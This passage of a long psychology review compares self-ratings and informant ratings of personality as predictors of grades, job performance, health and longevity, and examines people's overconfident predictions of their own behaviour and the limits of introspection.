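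Long, Carlson and Human (2023), in *Self as both target and judge*, used a week of recordings from 286 people and found that those who behaved more consistently described themselves more accurately, but better-adjusted people did not. The researchers suggest that consistent behavior gives people better information for judging themselves, as it would give an observer. A week of recordings may also capture consistent people's usual behavior better. If a man is sociable one week and withdrawn the next, an accurate description of his usual self will look wrong when compared with either week alone.

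Self-ratings can be hard to compare across cultures. *Assessing language background* describes a study in which Americans rated themselves as more talkative than Mexicans did. The validity of self-reports also differed between the two groups when researchers checked them against recordings. One possible reason is that people in each country had a different "average person" in mind.

The evidence on agreeableness is mixed outside daily life too. In *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews*, observers rated how 55 people came across in a mock job interview. These ratings correlated with the people's self-rated extraversion (.41) and agreeableness (.33), but not reliably with their other four self-rated traits. So people may know roughly how agreeable they are compared with others even if they miss their own lapses. But the sample is small, and the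 interval around the .33 correlation runs from .08 to .55.

The people who were with someone are best placed to judge how she behaved. In the second of two studies by Breil and colleagues, with 124 people in Germany, both the person and the interaction partner reported how sociably the person had behaved. More extraverted people were rated as more sociable in both sets of reports. *Complementing Human Behavior Assessment by Leveraging Personal Ubiquitous Devices and Social Links* evaluates a more general method, peer-ceived momentary assessment, in which peers use their own devices to rate a person in the moment. Combining such ratings with recordings would help separate Sun and Vazire's two readings. If the student's companion agreed with the coders that she had been rude, they were probably right, but if he thought she had been good company, they had probably misheard her.

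## Whether self-ratings or informant ratings better predict grades, work and health

Recordings show how someone behaves over a few days, but employers, universities and doctors usually care more about results that take months or years to appear, such as passing a course, doing a job well or staying healthy. Informants' personality ratings have predicted grades and job performance better than self-ratings have, while self-ratings have mostly been better at predicting depression and stress. Researchers can also use both sources together, so it matters how much each adds to the other.

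### What a second source adds

*Incremental validity* is what one source of ratings adds to a prediction once another source is already in use. Suppose self-ratings and a friend's ratings of conscientiousness each correlate .30 with grades and correlate .40 with each other. Let s and f be the correlations of the self-ratings and the friend's ratings with grades, and let a be the correlation between the two sets of ratings. The best weighted combination of the two then correlates with grades at

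R = √[(s² + f² − 2·a·s·f) / (1 − a²)]

which is √(.108 / .84), or .36. The explained variance in grades rises from 9 percent to 13 percent. If the two sets of ratings correlated .80 with each other, R would be only .32, because the friend would mostly repeat what the self-ratings already contained.

Self-ratings and informants' ratings usually agree little enough that combining them can improve prediction. In *The Prospective Predictive Power of Parent-Reported Personality Traits and Facets*, a study of adolescent girls, self-ratings and a parent's ratings correlated between .38 (agreeableness) and .63 (extraversion). If both ratings predicted an outcome equally well, using them together would raise the correlation with that outcome by about 20 percent for agreeableness and 11 percent for extraversion, compared with using either alone.

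A gain of this kind doesn't show that the friend or parent knows something the target can't, because any two equally good raters who make separate mistakes, including two friends, will predict better together than either does alone.

A rating can also predict an outcome and still add nothing. The weight that the self-ratings receive in the combination is

(s − a·f) / (1 − a²)

which is zero when s equals a·f. If the friend's ratings correlate .50 with grades and the two sets agree at .40, self-ratings that correlate .20 with grades are useless as a supplement, because .20 is what they would achieve just by partly echoing the friend's. If they correlate less than .20, their weight becomes negative. This happens in some of the studies below, and it doesn't mean that thinking oneself hardworking is bad for one's grades.

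### Grades and job performance

In their third meta-analysis, Connelly and Ones collected studies that used observers' personality ratings to predict academic achievement (usually grades) or job performance. They adjusted all results to the level of a single observer. Few of these studies also reported self-ratings, so Connelly and Ones took self-rating figures from earlier meta-analyses by Hough (1992) and Poropat (2009) for grades, and by Barrick and colleagues (2001) for job performance.

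The first table gives the correlations with academic achievement. The figures in parentheses are corrected for unreliability in the grades but not in the ratings.

| Trait | Observer samples | One observer | Self (Hough) | Self (Poropat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 9 | .37 (.41) | .23 (.25) | .17 (.18) |
| Extraversion | 7 | .32 (.35) | .07 (.08) | −.02 (−.02) |
| Emotional stability | 6 | .25 (.27) | .20 (.22) | .00 (.00) |
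| Openness | 4 | .17 (.18) | .13 (.14) | .07 (.08) |
| Agreeableness | 6 | .01 (.01) | .01 (.01) | .04 (.05) |

The observers' advantage is clearest for conscientiousness, where it is large whichever set of self-ratings you use. For emotional stability, the advantage depends on which earlier meta-analysis is right, because Hough found a correlation of .20 and Poropat found none.

The result for extraversion is odd, because there is no obvious reason why outgoing students should get much better grades. Ratings by high school principals, referees and interviewers had the highest correlations with grades, while those by friends and classmates had much lower and sometimes negative ones. Connelly and Ones suggest that a student who is energetic and sociable with the principal is pursuing achievement rather than company, so principals partly mistake conscientiousness for extraversion. Principals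 also probably have some idea of students' grades. If so, part of the correlation exists because grades influence the ratings, and the same may be true of principals' ratings of conscientiousness.

The observers in the job performance studies were mostly colleagues. Observer ratings of each trait came from six or seven samples, with about 1,100 to 1,200 people, compared with 143 to 239 samples for self-ratings. The last column shows the corrected correlation for one observer's ratings and self-ratings combined.

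| Trait | One observer | Self | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .23 (.29) | .12 (.20) | .31 |
| Openness | .18 (.22) | .03 (.04) | .22 |
| Emotional stability | .14 (.17) | .06 (.11) | .19 |
| Agreeableness | .13 (.17) | .06 (.11) | .18 |
| Extraversion | .08 (.11) | .06 (.11) | .14 |

The corrected figures probably understate the observers' advantage. Barrick and colleagues had also corrected self-ratings for *range restriction*, which lowers correlations because people who have been hired differ less from one another than applicants do. Connelly and Ones lacked the information to make the same correction for observer ratings. In the uncorrected figures, a colleague's rating of conscientiousness predicts performance almost twice as well as the person's own.

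Adding a colleague's rating of conscientiousness to the self-rating raises the correlation from .20 to .31, while adding the self-rating to the colleague's raises it only from .29 to .31. Oh, Wang and Mount (2011) reached the same conclusion in their own meta-analysis, *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*. Observers' ratings of all five traits predicted overall job performance better than self-ratings did. They also added meaningfully to self-ratings, but not the reverse. Research on the question was scarce, so the two meta-analyses probably share many of their studies, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

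One of the first of those studies, Mount, Barrick and Strauss's *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Big Five Personality Factors* (1994), covered 105 sales representatives. Supervisors, coworkers and customers rated the representatives' personalities, and each group's ratings of conscientiousness and extraversion predicted performance at least as well as the representatives' self-ratings did. Some of these correlations were between a supervisor's rating of someone's personality and the same supervisor's rating of that person's work. Connelly and Ones left those out because a supervisor who likes someone may rate both highly.

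Connelly and Ones also report much higher figures, such as a correlation of .55 between observers' ratings of conscientiousness and job performance. They point out that this exceeds the usual figure of about .50 for general mental ability, the best single predictor of performance in most research. But .55 is an estimate for the pooled ratings of an unlimited number of colleagues. Their figures imply that two colleagues' ratings of conscientiousness correlate about .28 with each other. If so, the average rating from three colleagues would correlate .40 with performance, and the average from five would correlate .45. Reaching .50 would take about twelve colleagues.

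Comparing these fully corrected figures with self-ratings can be misleading. Wihler, Blickle and colleagues (2022) write in *An integrative approach to more nuanced estimates of personality–job–performance relations* that observers' ratings have had coefficients nine times as high as those of self-ratings. In Connelly and Ones's results for job performance, this is true only of openness, and only for the fully corrected figures (.45 against .05).

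### From adolescence to age 29

Grades and supervisors' ratings both depend on someone's opinion of the target's work. Studies of outcomes less closely tied to school or work have found more mixed results.

*Unique predictive power of other-rated personality* (Luan, Poorthuis and colleagues, 2019) followed 186 adolescents from the Munich area. The participants rated their own personalities at 12 and 17. A parent and a best friend also rated them at 12, and both parents did so at 17. Of these participants, 153 reported on their lives at 29. The researchers predicted each outcome from the self-rating and one other person's rating together.

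Parents' and friends' ratings of children's openness predicted education better than the children's own ratings. Children whose parent rated them as more open at 12 tended to go further in school (a standardized weight of .45), and a best friend's rating also predicted this (.34). The weights for self-ratings were near zero. Mothers' ratings of openness at 17 predicted income at 29 (.42), while self-ratings again predicted almost nothing. Children whose fathers rated them as more neurotic at 17 tended to earn less later (−.38).

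Self-ratings of conscientiousness at 17 were essentially unrelated to education by themselves (r = −.08), but they received a weight of −.41 when combined with the mother's ratings. Luan and colleagues interpret this negative weight, which is of the kind described above, as a statistical suppression effect rather than as evidence that conscientious teenagers leave school early.

Self-ratings predicted feelings better than informant ratings did. Adolescents who rated themselves as neurotic at 12 or 17 reported more depression at 29, and their parents' and friends' ratings of neuroticism did not improve the prediction. Self-rated extraversion also predicted less depression and, in some of the analyses, higher self-esteem. Self-rated agreeableness at both ages predicted misbehavior such as stealing or driving drunk well, but a best friend's rating at 12 was equally useful (−.28, against −.23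 for the self-rating).

All the outcomes in this study were self-reported, so shared method variance should have favored the self-ratings. This bias may explain part of the self-ratings' success in predicting depression, and it makes the parent ratings' success in predicting education and income more impressive.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the parents' ratings. Bavarian schools start sorting children into academic and vocational tracks at around ten, so a parent rating a 12-year-old often already knew which kind of school the child attended. Luan and colleagues also suggest that parents' opinions may change how they raise their children. A mother who thinks her son is curious may buy him books and push him toward university, so her opinion may help bring about the outcome her rating predicts. The researchers tested many combinations of traits, raters and outcomes in a modest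 sample, so some individual results are probably due to chance.

Other people's ratings also predicted how participants would later see themselves. A best friend's rating of openness at 12 predicted the participant's self-rating at 29 (.34) better than the participant's own rating at 12 did (.12). By 17, self-ratings were the better predictor, with weights of about .50, compared with .14 to .21 for parents' ratings. Children may not have settled views of their own personalities at 12.

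Parents have had a similar advantage in predicting the consequences of inattention and hyperactivity. In *Predictive validity of parent- and self-rated ADHD symptoms in adolescence*, parents' ratings of adolescents' symptoms predicted several bad outcomes in early adulthood, even after accounting for the adolescents' own ratings. But neither source could accurately identify which adolescents would go on to have problems.

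### Health and length of life

Oltmanns, Ruggero and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Personality in the Mental and Physical Health*, studied 283 people who had worked at the World Trade Center site after the September 11 attacks. Most were men in law enforcement, and their average age was 55. Each nominated an informant who knew them well, and 70 percent of the informants were spouses. The researchers measured health in several ways, and their results show that whether self-ratings or informant ratings predict health better can depend heavily on the measure.

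| Outcome | How researchers measured it | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Stressful events | Interview with the responder | Self |
| Everyday functioning | Interview with the responder | Self |
| Mental disorders | Diagnostic interview | Each added to the other |
| Treatment costs | Health program's records | Each added to the other |
| Daily steps | Motion sensor worn at the waist | Informant |
| Body mass index | Measured height and weight | Informant |

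Self-ratings predicted outcomes better than informant ratings when the responders themselves supplied the information. The interviewers tried to prevent bias by meeting to agree on how stressful each event would be for an average person, but they only knew about events the responder had mentioned. Informant ratings were better at predicting activity measured by a motion sensor, which doesn't depend on anybody's account. People whom informants rated one standard deviation higher in conscientiousness took 616 more steps a day, with self-ratings held constant. The corresponding figure for self-ratings was 45. Higher informant-rated conscientiousness also went with a body mass index 1.3 points lower, compared with a difference of 0.1 for self-ratings.

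These differences are less certain than they look. Two weights may not differ even if only one is statistically significant. The reported intervals and the correlation of .52 between the two sets of ratings suggest that the gap of about 570 steps has a margin of error of roughly 620. The evidence favoring informants comes more from their doing better across several traits and both outcomes than from any one comparison.

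A spouse also sees how much the responder weighs and how active he is. If she rates him as undisciplined partly because he is overweight, her rating will predict his weight without revealing anything else about his character. The researchers collected the ratings and the health measures over the same three years, so "predict" here means "correlate with", not "forecast".

Self-ratings and informant ratings seemed to contribute different information about mental disorders. High self-rated neuroticism went with about eight times the odds of post-traumatic stress disorder and five times the odds of major depression. Informants' ratings of agreeableness and conscientiousness added information about some disorders. Oltmanns and colleagues also write that informant-rated conscientiousness had a large effect on major depression, but their own table shows that effect for self-ratings (an odds ratio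 of 0.14, compared with 1.03 for informants). Self-rated neuroticism and informant-rated conscientiousness both added to the prediction of responders' mental health care costs.

Oltmanns and colleagues report that informants have sometimes predicted outcomes better than the self, and cite research by Smith and colleagues (2008) on spouses' ratings and heart disease as an example. They also describe research by Wright and colleagues (2022) in which informants' ratings of conscientiousness and neuroticism predicted body mass index even after accounting for self-ratings. Among the responders, this was true of conscientiousness but not neuroticism.

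The longest study of this kind, *Your Friends Know How Long You Will Live* (Jackson, Connolly and colleagues, 2015), predicted longevity in 600 people whom researchers began following between 1935 and 1938, when most were in their mid-20s. Their friends rated their personalities at the time. According to Luan and colleagues, a single friend's ratings didn't predict longevity, but the average of three to eight friends' ratings predicted it better than self-ratings did. The predictive traits were conscientiousness among men and agreeableness and emotional stability among women. Friends' average ratings of men's openness also predicted how long the men lived, but added nothing to the prediction from the men's own ratings.

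Different traits could have mattered for men and women because they led different lives in the middle of the twentieth century. The difference could also be due to chance, since testing five traits separately in each sex gives ten chances of a false positive.

### Three explanations for the informants' advantage

Averaging several informants' ratings may explain some of their advantage over self-ratings, but not all of it. Averaging matters a great deal in the longevity study, where a single friend's ratings weren't enough. Using five friends instead of one can raise a correlation by half, as in the earlier example, which could easily make an undetectable relationship clear. But averaging can't explain the results for grades and job performance, which Connelly and Ones had adjusted to a single observer, or the results from Munich and the World Trade Center, where researchers compared the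 self with one other person at a time.

Another explanation is that the informants saw the target in the setting where the outcome was measured. The observers who predicted job performance were mostly colleagues, and those who predicted grades were people such as classmates and principals. A colleague's rating mostly reflects how conscientious the target is at work, which is what matters for predicting job performance, while the target's self-rating averages over work and home.

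This would explain why colleagues' ratings predict performance well although they agree poorly with self-ratings. It might also explain some of the Munich results. Luan and colleagues suggest that parents judge conscientiousness by homework and grades, while adolescents judge it by whether they keep promises to their friends. If so, both ratings could be accurate, but only the parents were rating what matters for getting into university.

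If this were the whole explanation, self-ratings should predict as well as informant ratings when researchers ask people about the right setting. Researchers have tried this by changing questionnaire items such as "I am organized" to "I am organized at work". According to Connelly and Ones, the evidence that this improves prediction is mixed.

If the setting explains informants' advantage, informants who have never seen the target at work should also lose it. Connelly and Ones knew of only one study that had tested this, by Hülsheger and Connelly (2010). In a sample of 97 people, friends from outside the workplace predicted job performance considerably better than the people themselves did, and about as well as colleagues do in other research. This is the best evidence against the setting explanation, but a correlation from 97 people has a margin of error of about .20, and friends hear a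 lot about one another's jobs. The setting probably still makes some difference.

Perhaps the most familiar explanation is that people distort their self-ratings, either to impress readers or because they deceive themselves. This lowers correlations only if some people distort more than others. Luan and colleagues cite evidence that some do, and that informants tend to be more uniformly positive. Wihler and colleagues report that observers also distort their ratings, but less than people distort their own.

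The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. Researchers have built questionnaires to detect people who present themselves too favorably, but Connelly and Ones describe the results as disappointing. They also found that, on every trait, self-ratings predicted the first impressions targets made on strangers as well as an informant's ratings did. The corrected correlations were .24 and .25 for conscientiousness, and .36 and .37 for openness. If self-ratings were generally full of distortion, they should have predicted first impressions less well than informant ratings too.

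However, distorted self-ratings may predict first impressions unusually well, because people who overrate themselves may lead strangers to overrate them too. Kenny gives the example of a man who wrongly thinks he is athletic and dresses accordingly. Strangers can't check such a person's opinion of himself against his work, but a supervisor eventually can. So the result counts against distortion as the only explanation, as Connelly and Ones conclude, but distortion may still play a part.

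### When the self supplies the outcome

The informants' advantage at work also depends on who judges the work. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis of 115 samples and 37,752 people, found a correlation of only .22 between people's ratings of their own performance and their supervisors' ratings. Correcting for measurement error raised this to .34. Because self-ratings and supervisors' ratings agree so little, a study that measured performance by employees' own ratings could easily find that self-rated personality predicted it better than informants' ratings of personality did.

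The same artifact may have helped self-ratings predict depression in Munich and stress among the responders. The predictor and the outcome came from the same point of view, as they do when a colleague's ratings predict a supervisor's.

Self-ratings probably have a real advantage in predicting feelings. Besides the beeper study described earlier, Connelly and Ones cite one other study in which self-ratings predicted daily records of emotion better than informants' ratings did. Relying on self-reports is harder to justify for job performance.

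### Separating what each side sees

Comparing the two sources as wholes leaves open which part of each rating does the predicting. McAbee and Connelly's *trait-reputation-identity model*, proposed in 2016, divides the ratings into parts. As Wihler and colleagues describe it, *trait* is what self-ratings and observers' ratings have in common. *Reputation* is what observers share with one another but not with the target, and *identity* is what appears only in the self-rating. Each observer also has a view that nobody else shares. In simplified form:

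self-rating = trait + identity

observer's rating = trait + reputation + that observer's own view

The model treats these parts as unrelated and requires at least two observers, because one observer's ratings can't separate the person's reputation from that observer's own opinion. If the trait counts equally in both kinds of rating, the correlation between self-ratings and an observer's ratings gives the trait's share of the variance. Subtracting that from the correlation between two observers gives reputation's share. In Connelly and Ones's data, before any correction, colleagues' ratings of conscientiousness correlate .18 with self-ratings and about .28 with one another. So the trait would account for about 18 percent of the variance in a colleague's ratings and reputation for about 10 percent. The rest, more than two thirds, would be particular to that colleague or random error.

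In 2021, Connelly and colleagues applied the model to job performance, helpfulness toward coworkers and toward the organization, and students' grade averages. According to Wihler and colleagues, the reputation part was related to the outcomes in 13 of 20 tests, while the trait part, which everyone agrees on, was related to them in only 4. That is surprising if we think of the trait part as the person's real personality. It suggests that informants often predict better because they see things the target doesn't.

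Counting significant results is a crude way to compare the two parts, and other applications of the model have favored the trait part. Blickle and colleagues (2018) studied people's motivation to engage in office politics for their own benefit, and found that the trait part was related to career success but reputation and identity weren't. Wihler and colleagues suspect that the trait part predicted poorly in the 2021 study because the Big Five are too broad to predict specific kinds of performance. They matched each trait to a relevant kind of performance in five samples totaling 571 employees, each rated by themselves and two coworkers. For all five traits, the three raters' shared view of an employee's personality predicted their shared view of the employee's performance. But the same three people supplied both sets of ratings, and although the method removes each rater's individual bias,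 it doesn't remove a mistake that all three share.

The names of the model's components can also mislead. "Trait" includes any error that the self and observers share, as when a careless man believes he is careful and has persuaded his colleagues of it. "Identity" includes knowledge that only the target has, such as Laura's awareness of her anxiety. "Reputation" can include knowledge that the target lacks, as when colleagues notice that someone misses deadlines and he doesn't. It can also include an unfair opinion that his colleagues share. If his supervisor shares it too, that opinion will still predict his performance rating and perhaps his next promotion.

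Performance ratings can't easily separate these possibilities, because they are mostly opinion themselves. Wihler and colleagues describe an analysis by Hoffman and colleagues (2010) in which 62 percent of the variance in such ratings was specific to the individual rater and another 19 percent depended on the rater's role, such as supervisor or peer.

Longevity is a better test because a supervisor doesn't decide it. Friends' pooled ratings predicted how long people lived better than people's own ratings did, even though the friends made them when everyone was young. The friends had probably noticed careless habits, such as reckless driving or heavy drinking, that the person hadn't thought much about. Being well thought of might also lengthen someone's life a little, by bringing a better job or more help during illness, but that seems less likely to explain the result.

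## Predicting one's own future choices

The friends in the longevity study rated general character, and their ratings predicted the result of decades of behavior. Forecasting a single choice is a different task, because the choice also depends on how that particular day goes. People overestimate how often they will do what they intend, and observers who know far less about them often predict their choices more accurately. Laura knows whether she intends to give blood in two weeks, and the decision is hers, but an observer who has to guess may still make the better forecast.

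### What goes into a forecast

Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed in 2006 that people predict whether they will do something by starting from how strongly they intend to do it. For example, someone can tell at once how much she wants to give blood, but it is much harder to work out how likely she is to turn up, so she bases her estimate on the strength of her intention. She may then lower the estimate because she has a busy week coming, but usually not by enough.

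Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, add that people often picture the event itself, and that these pictures tend to be idealized and too simple. Laura imagines walking to the clinic after lunch, but not lunch running late. The same habit distorts people's predictions of when they will finish a task.

Laura's colleague Tom can't feel her intention, so he will probably base his guess on how many people give blood at these clinics and whether Laura has done so before. Laura has the same facts, and knows her own record better than he does, but she gives them little weight.

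Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, describes evidence that people forecast differently for themselves and for others. Students predicting their own exam results put too much weight on the score they are aiming for, but when they predict another student's result, they rely more on that student's past results, which are a better guide. Dunning also cites a 2010 study by Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler in which people thought their own futures were more open than other people's and more strongly shaped by intentions and desires. He calls this habit *misguided exceptionalism*, because people understand human behavior fairly well but exempt themselves from what they know.

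### Good deeds, predicted and done

People typically think they are more likely than their peers to act generously. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked whether this is because people think too well of themselves or too badly of others. Participants predicted what they and their peers would do in a given situation, and the researchers then found out what people did.

The table shows the results Dunning reports from this and later studies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In the puzzle study, a research assistant deliberately spilled a box of jigsaw pieces as if by accident.

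| Behavior | Predicted for self | Predicted for peers | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Picking up puzzle pieces, alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Picking up puzzle pieces, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

People's errors are mostly in predictions about themselves, which were 23 to 67 percentage points too high. In the daffodil study, 83 in 100 students predicted that they would buy a daffodil, and 43 did. Even if every buyer had predicted it, at least 40 in 100 students must have been wrong about themselves. Someone who predicted that nobody would buy one would have been wrong about 43 in 100.

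Dunning stresses how accurate the predictions for peers were, but they were too high in every row, by 22 and 27 points for the puzzle pieces. People in that study were right that others would help less in company. They expected a drop of 22 points, and the actual drop was 27. They expected no drop in their own helping.

In several of these studies, one group predicted what they would do and a comparable group faced the real situation. This design can measure only the average error, since nobody's prediction is compared with their own behavior. But it avoids the *question-behavior effect*, which *Promoting the Return of Lapsed Blood Donors* (2014) describes. Asking people whether they intend to do something can make them more likely to do it. When the same people predict and then act, this effect should make their predictions look more accurate than they are, so it can't explain why the predictions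 are too high.

Some participants may have wanted to impress the researchers. Few students would want to tell a psychologist that they wouldn't help someone pick up a puzzle. This may explain part of the error, but people also overestimate how likely they are to finish ordinary household jobs, which are less embarrassing to leave undone.

The error also varies between cultures. Dunning describes a study in which children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many candies they would give to other children, then had the chance to give some a week later. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave many fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted. Both groups accurately predicted their peers' giving. The difference between the groups suggests that introspection alone does not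 explain overprediction.

A more recent study leaves it less clear whether people misjudge themselves or their peers. For *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse*, Helion, Ulichney and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,023 people at an American university in the first weeks of the Covid-19 lockdowns. Participants thought they were doing more than their peers to stop the disease spreading, but the peers' own reports showed that they had exaggerated the difference. The survey asked about current behavior instead of future choices, and it relied entirely on self-reports. If people described their own behavior accurately, they were too cynical about their peers, which is the opposite of what Epley and Dunning found. The two results agree if everyone inflated their own efforts.

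### Sorting people and getting the average right

The percentages above show only mean-level bias. Epley and Dunning also measured rank-order accuracy in four experiments, reported in their 2006 paper *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction*. Self-predictions of desirable behavior were too high on average, while predictions for peers had relatively little bias. But self-predictions distinguished the people who would act from those who wouldn't better than peer predictions did.

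The size of this second advantage depends on what the observer knows. An observer who makes the same estimate for every student can't distinguish between them. In the voting study, which Poon and colleagues credit to the 2006 paper, each student told a peer five things about themselves, such as how interested they were in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won. The peers' predictions correlated .48 with who voted, compared with .51 for the students' own predictions.

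Dunning takes this as evidence that self-predictions have no real advantage even in the correlational sense. But the five pieces of information came from the students themselves, and some were about their feelings, so the peers were using a summary of the students' self-knowledge. The result suggests that what people know about themselves is useful and easy to pass on, and that they make mistakes when they use it to predict their own behavior.

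The cost of a biased forecast can outweigh the benefit of knowing more. If u is the standard deviation of the forecasts, v is the standard deviation of the outcomes and r is the correlation between them, then:

average squared error = bias² + u² + v² − 2·r·u·v

If voters are scored 1 and nonvoters 0, and 61 percent of students vote, the standard deviation of the outcomes (v) is .49. An observer who gives every student a 67 percent chance of voting has a bias of .06 and an average squared error of .24. If the students' forecasts for themselves average 90 percent, have a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure) and correlate .51 with voting, their average squared error is .26. This is slightly worse than the observer's, even though the observer doesn't distinguish between students. Subtracting 29 points from every self-forecast would reduce the students' error to .18.

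When a question allows only yes or no, bias can also make it harder to tell who will act from who won't, because nearly everyone may give the same answer, however much each person privately knows. If 90 percent of students say they will vote and 61 percent do, the correlation can't exceed .42, even if every voter said yes. The .51 presumably comes from a graded question, such as how likely the student was to vote.

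### How long a romance will last

People may exaggerate when predicting whether they will vote or give to charity, because one answer is obviously right. Forecasts about a relationship can be biased in other ways, but other people can observe the same couple and make their own forecasts. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions about Dating Relationships*, MacDonald and Ross (1999) asked university students, their roommates and their parents to rate the students' relationships and predict how long they would last. According to *Psychologists Explore Why Relationships Last* (1997), an American Psychological Association press release on the research, there were 74 students, and the researchers checked on the couples after six months and again a year later.

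The roommates made the most accurate forecasts, followed by the parents and then the students. The students were more confident than either group of observers, and they focused mainly on the strengths of the relationship.

However, the students' ratings of how good the relationship was predicted whether it would last a year better than the roommates' or parents' ratings did. A student who gave her relationship a mediocre rating had good evidence that it might end, but she didn't give that evidence enough weight in her forecast. She may have treated the question as a test of loyalty, because predicting a breakup felt uncomfortably close to planning one. Or she may have thought that wanting to stay together would be enough to make the relationship last.

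The roommates may have made better forecasts because they were more pessimistic about student relationships in general, not because they understood the couple better. If many of these relationships end within a year, a pessimistic roommate will forecast well without any insight into a particular one. Roommates' ratings of relationship quality were also less informative than students' ratings, which fits this explanation.

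MacDonald and Ross collected the observers' forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, which matters because friends often say after a breakup that they saw it coming. Bleske-Rechek, Gunseor and Nguyen point out in *I "Knew" They Wouldn't Last* that what seems clear about a relationship in hindsight is often unclear beforehand.

Researchers still can't accurately predict whether or when a particular relationship will end either, according to *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting* (Gordon, Thorson and colleagues, 2025). Joel and colleagues (2020) analyzed 43 datasets on couples and found that the best relationship-specific predictors of relationship quality included how committed people thought their partner was and how appreciated they felt. This suggests that people in a relationship have useful information about it. But relationship quality in such research is largely the partners'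 own opinion, so shared method variance probably accounts for some of the predictors' accuracy.

People also fail to apply base rates to their own marriages. Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, describes a survey in which 137 people applying for marriage licenses correctly estimated that half of marriages end in divorce, but most put their own chance of divorce at zero.

### Too much weight on present intentions

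Koehler and Poon tested their explanation about two weeks before a campus blood donation clinic by asking students how strongly they intended to give blood and how likely they were to do it. According to Poon and colleagues, the students' predictions closely followed the strength of their intentions. Only 20 percent of the students gave blood, and donations increased with intention much less than the predictions implied.

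In another experiment, Koehler and Poon asked participants how likely they were to take part in a future online survey for a student's research project. They told some participants that their help was crucial and others only that it would be helpful. The word "crucial" strengthened people's intentions and raised their predictions, but had relatively little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey began hardly changed people's predictions, but substantially increased participation. People had given too much weight to their motivation and too little to whether they would remember.

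Dunning reports a similar result for saving money. People offered a service that would monitor their spending and give them tips thought it would make almost no difference to them, because they believed the result depended on how much they intended to save. People assigned to the service were about 11 percent more likely to meet their budget goals. Those who predicted its effect on other people expected a 17 percent increase, which was too high but closer than the predictions people made about themselves.

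Poon and colleagues tested whether people forecast better when someone reminds them of what could go wrong. One group, shoppers leaving a hardware store, estimated their chance of finishing a home or garden project within 30 days. Another group, reached by telephone, had three months to complete something they hadn't started.

| | Hardware store | Telephone survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of finishing | 92% | 67% |
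| Actually finished | 75% | 31% |
| Average prediction when made before rating obstacles | 92% | 64% |
| Average prediction when made after rating obstacles | 89% | 69% |

Thinking about obstacles before predicting made no reliable difference. People in the telephone survey rated the obstacles about the same afterward as beforehand, so they hadn't underestimated them. A statistical model that combined people's predictions with their obstacle ratings did no better than the predictions alone. Poon and colleagues conclude that people know something may get in the way but still treat a strong intention as if it nearly guaranteed success.

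In the telephone survey, people's predictions rose significantly more steeply with the strength of their intentions than their success rates did. The evidence from the hardware store is weaker because almost 80 percent of the shoppers gave their intention the highest possible rating. Both studies relied on people's own reports of whether they had finished, so if some exaggerated, the true gap between prediction and behavior was larger than measured.

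Experience didn't seem to help. People aged 40 and over in the telephone survey overestimated their chance of finishing by 38 points, compared with 33 for younger people.

### What introspection adds

A person who predicts her behavior from her intentions assumes that she knows what causes her to act. In their 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know this. They thought people usually explain their own behavior by asking what would plausibly cause it, which an outsider can do equally well. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may have thought about why people in general enjoy parties and then checked that nobody he disliked had come, without examining his own enjoyment.

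Nisbett and Wilson tested this by comparing people's explanations with observers' guesses. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a crisis counselor job. The researchers varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced them. Observers who hadn't seen a file guessed how each fact would influence such judgments. The researchers measured each fact's actual effect by comparing the judgments of readers whose files included it with those of readers whose files didn't.

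| Judgment | Correlation of readers' explanations with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' explanations with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | .99 | .94 |
| How much they liked her | .89 | −.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | .84 | .14 |
| How flexible she would be | .77 | .11 |

The readers explained their judgments of intelligence very accurately, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated .98 with the actual effects. For the other judgments, the readers and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a correct explanation should count as evidence of introspective awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation.

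One objection is that a person's explanation and an observer's may match and both be right. Laura and everyone watching will say she stopped her car because the light turned red, but she may still know her reason directly. The match shows only that observers don't need her explanation. Nisbett and Wilson reply that if the readers could see why they liked the applicant, they shouldn't have made the same mistakes as people who had never read the file. This is a good reply for liking, but it leaves open whether the readers had direct access to their reasons when they judged intelligence.

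The correlations are also weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they appear. Each one compares averages across only five facts, so it has to reach about .88 to be statistically significant. Averaging hides differences between readers too. If the spilled coffee made one woman like the applicant less and another like the applicant more, and both said so, their accurate explanations would cancel out.

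Smith and Miller (1978) argued more broadly that Nisbett and Wilson had stated an unfalsifiable thesis and had defined causes in a way that kept participants from observing them. The effect of the coffee, for example, was a difference between two groups of readers, and no reader saw both files. Smith and Miller also reanalyzed the Nisbett and Bellows data and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. They recommended asking when people have such access instead of whether they have it. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm later sided with Nisbett and Wilson because participants failed to identify the variable that the researchers had manipulated.

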